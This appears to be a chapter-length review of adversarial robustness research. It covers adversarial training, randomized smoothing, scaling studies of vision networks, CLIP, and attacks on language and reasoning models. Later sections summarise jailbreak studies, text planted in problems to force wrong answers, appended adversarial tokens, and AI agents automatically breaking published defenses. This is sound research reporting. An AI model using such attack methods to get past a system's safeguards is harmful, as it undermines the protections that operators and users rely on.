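An ordinary network classifies about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Madry and colleagues' model was about eight points less accurate on those images and still misclassified more than half of the images under attack. The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues predicts the lower accuracy on unaltered images, since the defended network stops using features that are useful but non-robust.

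MNIST is the exception because its pixels are nearly always black or white. A change of 0.3 can't move a pixel past the middle of the range, so even a simple brightness threshold, which wouldn't work on photographs, would undo most of the perturbation.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the attack used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that networks trained on max-norm perturbations gain only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images can decline if training goes on too long. The defense also suffers if the attack used in training is weak. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training reached 30% robust accuracy, well below adversarial training alone, because the encoding made the training attack less effective.

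### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

A mathematical guarantee of robustness removes the need to keep searching for stronger attacks. Randomized smoothing provides one for any classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far this answer can be trusted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If the most frequent label has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the second most frequent has $p_B$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

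$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. As before, $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a given value. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is $0.25\times 2.56=0.64$.

The proof works because a small perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The top label loses the most probability if the boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. In that worst case, its probability falls from $\Phi(1.28)$ to $\Phi(1.28-\|\delta\|_2/0.5)$. It is still 74% after a move of 0.32 and reaches 50% at 0.64, where another label could become equally likely.

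Ford and colleagues' formula also gives 0.64 for an error rate of 10% in the same noise, but it only estimates how close an ordinary network's errors are likely to be. The smoothed classifier cannot change its answer within that distance.

The guarantee covers only small changes. An L2 change of 0.64, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about three grey levels. The standard test's max-norm limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, so the guarantee doesn't cover that test. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a change of 0.64, spread evenly, alters each value by less than half a grey level.

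Larger radii require stronger noise, and a standard deviation of 0.5 is half the brightness range. The network has to recognize objects in extremely grainy pictures, which lowers its accuracy. The classifier also has to process many noisy copies of each image, and because it can only estimate the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The theorem guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that methods with guarantees could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

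### Progress since 2020

The model that led Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 table in 2020 with 59.53% later ranked 32nd on RobustBench, according to an undated copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website. Much of the competition has been over training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but one model ranked close to the 2020 leader used 10 million synthetic images and another used 100 million.

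In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy under adversarial training depends on model size and on the amount and quality of synthetic data. They used the results to allocate computing power more efficiently, and their best model reached 74% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. But their fitted curves flatten near 90%, and they considered it impractical to get much beyond 74% by scale alone. People also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, so a perfect score is the wrong target for this test.

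*MeanSparse* (2024) added a step to adversarially trained networks. The step removes small deviations of the networks' internal values from their average. The reported robust accuracy was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, the latter with a budget of 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 result had risen by about 16 points in four years, but changes of 3% per pixel could still cause a quarter of the images to be misclassified.

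Researchers have also begun to automate adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues asked AI agents to break published defenses, starting from the original code. One agent broke 75% of a set of defenses written as clean, homework-style exercises, but only 13% of the published defenses. The researchers attribute the gap largely to the difficulty of working with untidy research code. AI agents have improved considerably since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what they can do now.

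Many defenses for language models likewise looked effective against a fixed list of attacks but failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Poor testing or a deep cause?

One could argue that this record mainly reflects careless evaluation and is weak evidence about adversarial examples. Some findings support this argument. Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defenses with already well-known tools, and describe the problem with the original evaluations as "methodological rather than technical". Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that most papers on detectors ignored even basic precautions.

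Poor testing explains why so many researchers believed their defenses worked, but not why the defended networks were still easy to fool. If bad evaluation had been the only problem, better evaluation should have confirmed a fair number of the defenses. Instead, most of the thirteen added no robustness, and the defended networks' accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended network.

The failures are still limited evidence that the cause is deep. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and many published defenses share the same few ideas, so there have been fewer independent attempts than papers. Most defenses also tried to block or filter the perturbations without addressing why the network responds to them. They would have failed in the same way if the cause were simple but none of them addressed it.

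Adversarial training is better evidence because it does not depend on a correct guess about what causes the errors. It searches for them directly and trains the network to correct them, and independent researchers have tested it thoroughly. If the errors were a superficial fault, adversarial training should have removed nearly all of them with little effort or loss of accuracy. On photographs it has removed only some of them, despite years of additional data and computing power, and it has usually lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

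Several explanations still fit this result. Networks may have had too little data to learn robust classification, since they improved with more training images. They may also have been relying on non-robust features, which would explain why they lost accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) reviewed the defenses known at the time and found neither an efficient solution nor a fully accepted explanation.

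## Larger models and more training data

If adversarial examples came mainly from overfitting, networks trained on far more images should have fewer of them. A design without convolutional layers, such as the vision transformer, should avoid them if they were a quirk of early convolutional networks. Researchers can now test both predictions because training sets have grown from about a million images to billions and many systems use vision transformers. A fair test uses networks trained in the ordinary way, because adversarial training would change the result regardless of the amount of data.

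### From 1.3 million images to 300 million

Early results were mixed. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied the size of an Inception v3 network and found that, without adversarial training, a medium-sized version resisted attacks best. The paper suggested that larger ones might overfit in some respect. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) varied the amount of training data for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found a range of training set sizes in which robustness and ordinary accuracy traded off.

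In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison of ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs) trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. They attacked each network on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using white-box PGD with eight steps and a budget of one grey level. The table gives accuracy under attack. The last number in a ViT's name is its patch width in pixels.

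| Network | Parameters | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 million | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 million | 4.8% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 17.2% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
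| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 million | 16.0% | 24.7% | 17.6% |

Without an attack, these networks got between 71.5% and 86.7% of the photographs right. The average accuracy under attack was 10.6% with the smallest training set, 14.9% with the middle one and 13.9% with the largest. So 230 times more data raised accuracy under attack by about three percentage points, and the strong form of the overfitting prediction failed.

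With more training data, the ResNets' average accuracy under attack rose from about 6% to 15%, as one would expect if overfitting were a partial cause. But both of the smaller transformers became easier to attack, even though they got better at classifying ordinary photographs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that larger models and larger datasets improve robustness. Their figures support this for the ResNets and, less consistently, for the larger transformers.

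The test has gaps. Each entry comes from a single trained network, and all of the networks finished training on the same 1.3 million images, which they could still have overfitted. More data also wouldn't help when networks memorize wrong labels. In Sanyal and colleagues' theory, this memorization makes a network more vulnerable as a noisy dataset grows.

The choice of attack affects the results more than any factor in the table. Under FGSM, a one-step attack, the largest ResNet trained on the most data kept 52.7% accuracy, almost three times its accuracy under PGD with the same perturbation budget. Testing with FGSM alone would have made scale look far more helpful.

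### Convolutional networks and transformers

Some early tests suggested that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), which used PGD and AutoAttack, reported robust accuracy of 55.4% for a small transformer and at most 30.0% for convolutional networks, with a perturbation budget of 0.001.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier comparisons of transformers and CNNs had not separated the effect of design from the effects of network size and training. They therefore compared ResNet-50, a CNN with 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. Both were trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, and their accuracy on unaltered images was 76.9% and 76.8%, respectively.

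| AutoAttack budget | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The transformer's lead shrank to four points, and it appeared only when changes to the image were limited to about a quarter of a grey level, which is too small to be preserved in an ordinary image file. With a standard limit, neither network classified any image correctly.

Other comparisons disagree about the ranking. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) tried six white-box attacks and found transformers just as vulnerable as other models. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023) used PGD with several budgets and found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks. It also found that, for a given design, models trained with labels were always less robust than those trained without them. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers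 in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) notes the conflicting conclusions and shows that the strength of the attack can affect the comparison.

The disagreement is over small differences between networks that all do badly under attack. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), normally trained models had similar robustness curves under AutoAttack, and model size made little difference. Pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet helped two families of networks but hurt a third, the Swin transformers. Size does help when models are trained on adversarial examples. According to OpenAI researchers, a model with about a billion parameters trained this way reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255.

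So the prediction that a new design would eliminate the effect also failed. The perturbations that work do vary with the design, though. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested one-grey-level perturbations made for one type of network on the other type, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points for the networks trained on the most data. But perturbations this small tend to transfer poorly anyway, and when larger perturbations were allowed, the strongest attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark did transfer from a ResNet to a transformer.

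### Ordinary corruption

Scale has clearly helped networks handle image damage that was not designed to fool them. ImageNet-C is a set of photographs with added noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults, each at several strengths. The table compares the accuracy of four of Bhojanapalli and colleagues' networks on ImageNet-C with their accuracy under the PGD attack.

| Network | Corrupted photographs, 1.3 million → 300 million training images | PGD, one grey level |
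|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101x1 | 50.2% → 59.0% | 2.0% → 8.1% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 54.5% → 73.4% | 10.5% → 17.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.2% → 67.7% | 14.3% → 5.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 49.3% → 76.1% | 13.0% → 19.7% |

ViT-B/16 improved by 15 points on corrupted photographs but lost nine points under adversarial attack. Architecture also affects how well a model handles corruption. Bai and colleagues' transformer had a corruption error score of 48.0, compared with 57.9 for the matched ResNet. The best training recipe they found for the ResNet lowered its score only to 52.3.

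Ford and colleagues' formula helps to explain why a network can become far better at handling random noise while its nearest errors stay very close to the original inputs.

The broadest recent study of scale measures mostly the first kind of robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They call their alterations adversarial attacks, but these were geometric masks, random changes, ordinary corruptions and changes of style, with no gradient search and no limit on size. Among images that a model first got right, the percentage it got wrong after the alteration followed

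$$E = 55.53-3.16\log_{10}N,$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion lowers $E$ from about 36% to 23%. Even this modest slope may flatter the data, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points.

The most resistant model in that study, with an error rate of 10.3%, was the largest DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels on a curated image collection. Yet *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that the performance of a small DINOv2 collapsed under plain PGD on every measure, although the model coped well with blur, JPEG compression and conversion to grey. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) also calls DINOv2 "extremely vulnerable", based on tests with white-box PGD.

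### Models that learn from images and text

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", so it can be tested on a benchmark without first training on that benchmark's training set. This removes one opportunity for overfitting.

CLIP is still very easy to attack. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that attacks reduced CLIP's accuracy from 85.12% to 0.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.14% to 0.29% on CIFAR-100. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy averaged under 4% across 15 datasets when attacked using PGD with 100 steps and perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255.

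Results are less uniform for systems that answer questions about pictures. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) used untargeted PGD to attack the images given to two open models. Both lost accuracy, but the loss for Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision levelled off at about 10 percentage points as the perturbations grew. This may be real resistance. But a large enough perturbation can erase the picture entirely, so the plateau could also mean that the attack was poor or that the model could answer many questions without the image.

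### Language models

Attacks on language models test whether scale alone makes a model hard to fool. They can't determine whether image networks respond to invisible patterns, because they usually add or change words, which a reader can see.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Even the smallest classified at least 98% of spam examples correctly without an attack, so the errors under attack did not come from a lack of ability. The main attack used the model's gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to append to the text.

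On film reviews, this attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Size helped consistently in only one test, where Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, which works more efficiently on larger models.

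*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) also found almost no correlation between a model's size and the success of attempts to get past its safety training (+0.11, not statistically significant). But models trained on more text resisted the simpler attempts better.

### More reasoning before the answer

Researchers can also give a trained model more computing time for each answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which OpenAI published in January 2025. They let two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, work for longer before answering, without training them against the attacks.

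The benefit of longer reasoning was clearest on problems with only one right answer. When text was planted in arithmetic problems to produce a wrong answer, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time grew, provided the attacker's effort stayed the same. Longer reasoning made little difference to some requests for harmful information, which the researchers attributed to unclear rules about what the model should refuse. White-box attacks with unrestricted control over part of the model's internal input still succeeded almost every time, even with longer reasoning.

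Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its rules. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels each took about 16, so the number of attempts did not rise steadily with the reasoning level.

In the test most relevant here, Zaremba and colleagues showed a version of o1 photographs that other researchers had perturbed by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. Longer reasoning improved its accuracy on both the perturbed and the unaltered photographs, so part of the gain may simply be better recognition. Because the perturbations weren't designed for o1, this tested whether they transferred to it, a much milder test than the white-box attacks on CLIP.

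Later studies found limits to this benefit. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also found it in smaller open models, but extra computation reduced robustness when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) included white-box image attacks and found that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust. Less robust models benefited when the attack budget was smaller. Reasoning may not help much if the part of the model that processes the image has already represented a panda as a dog.

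### Commercial systems in 2026

That panda comes from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), which shows altered pictures submitted to current commercial systems through their ordinary web pages. Three systems described the panda as a dog, and three described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. The systems tested include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attackers had no access to the models' weights, so the errors must have carried over from other models.

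These examples were selected, so they show that such errors still occur but not how often. Because the companies keep the weights private, outside researchers can't run the white-box attacks that brought CLIP's accuracy close to zero. The smallest change that would fool these systems is not publicly known, and the newest models may not have had even this kind of public test.
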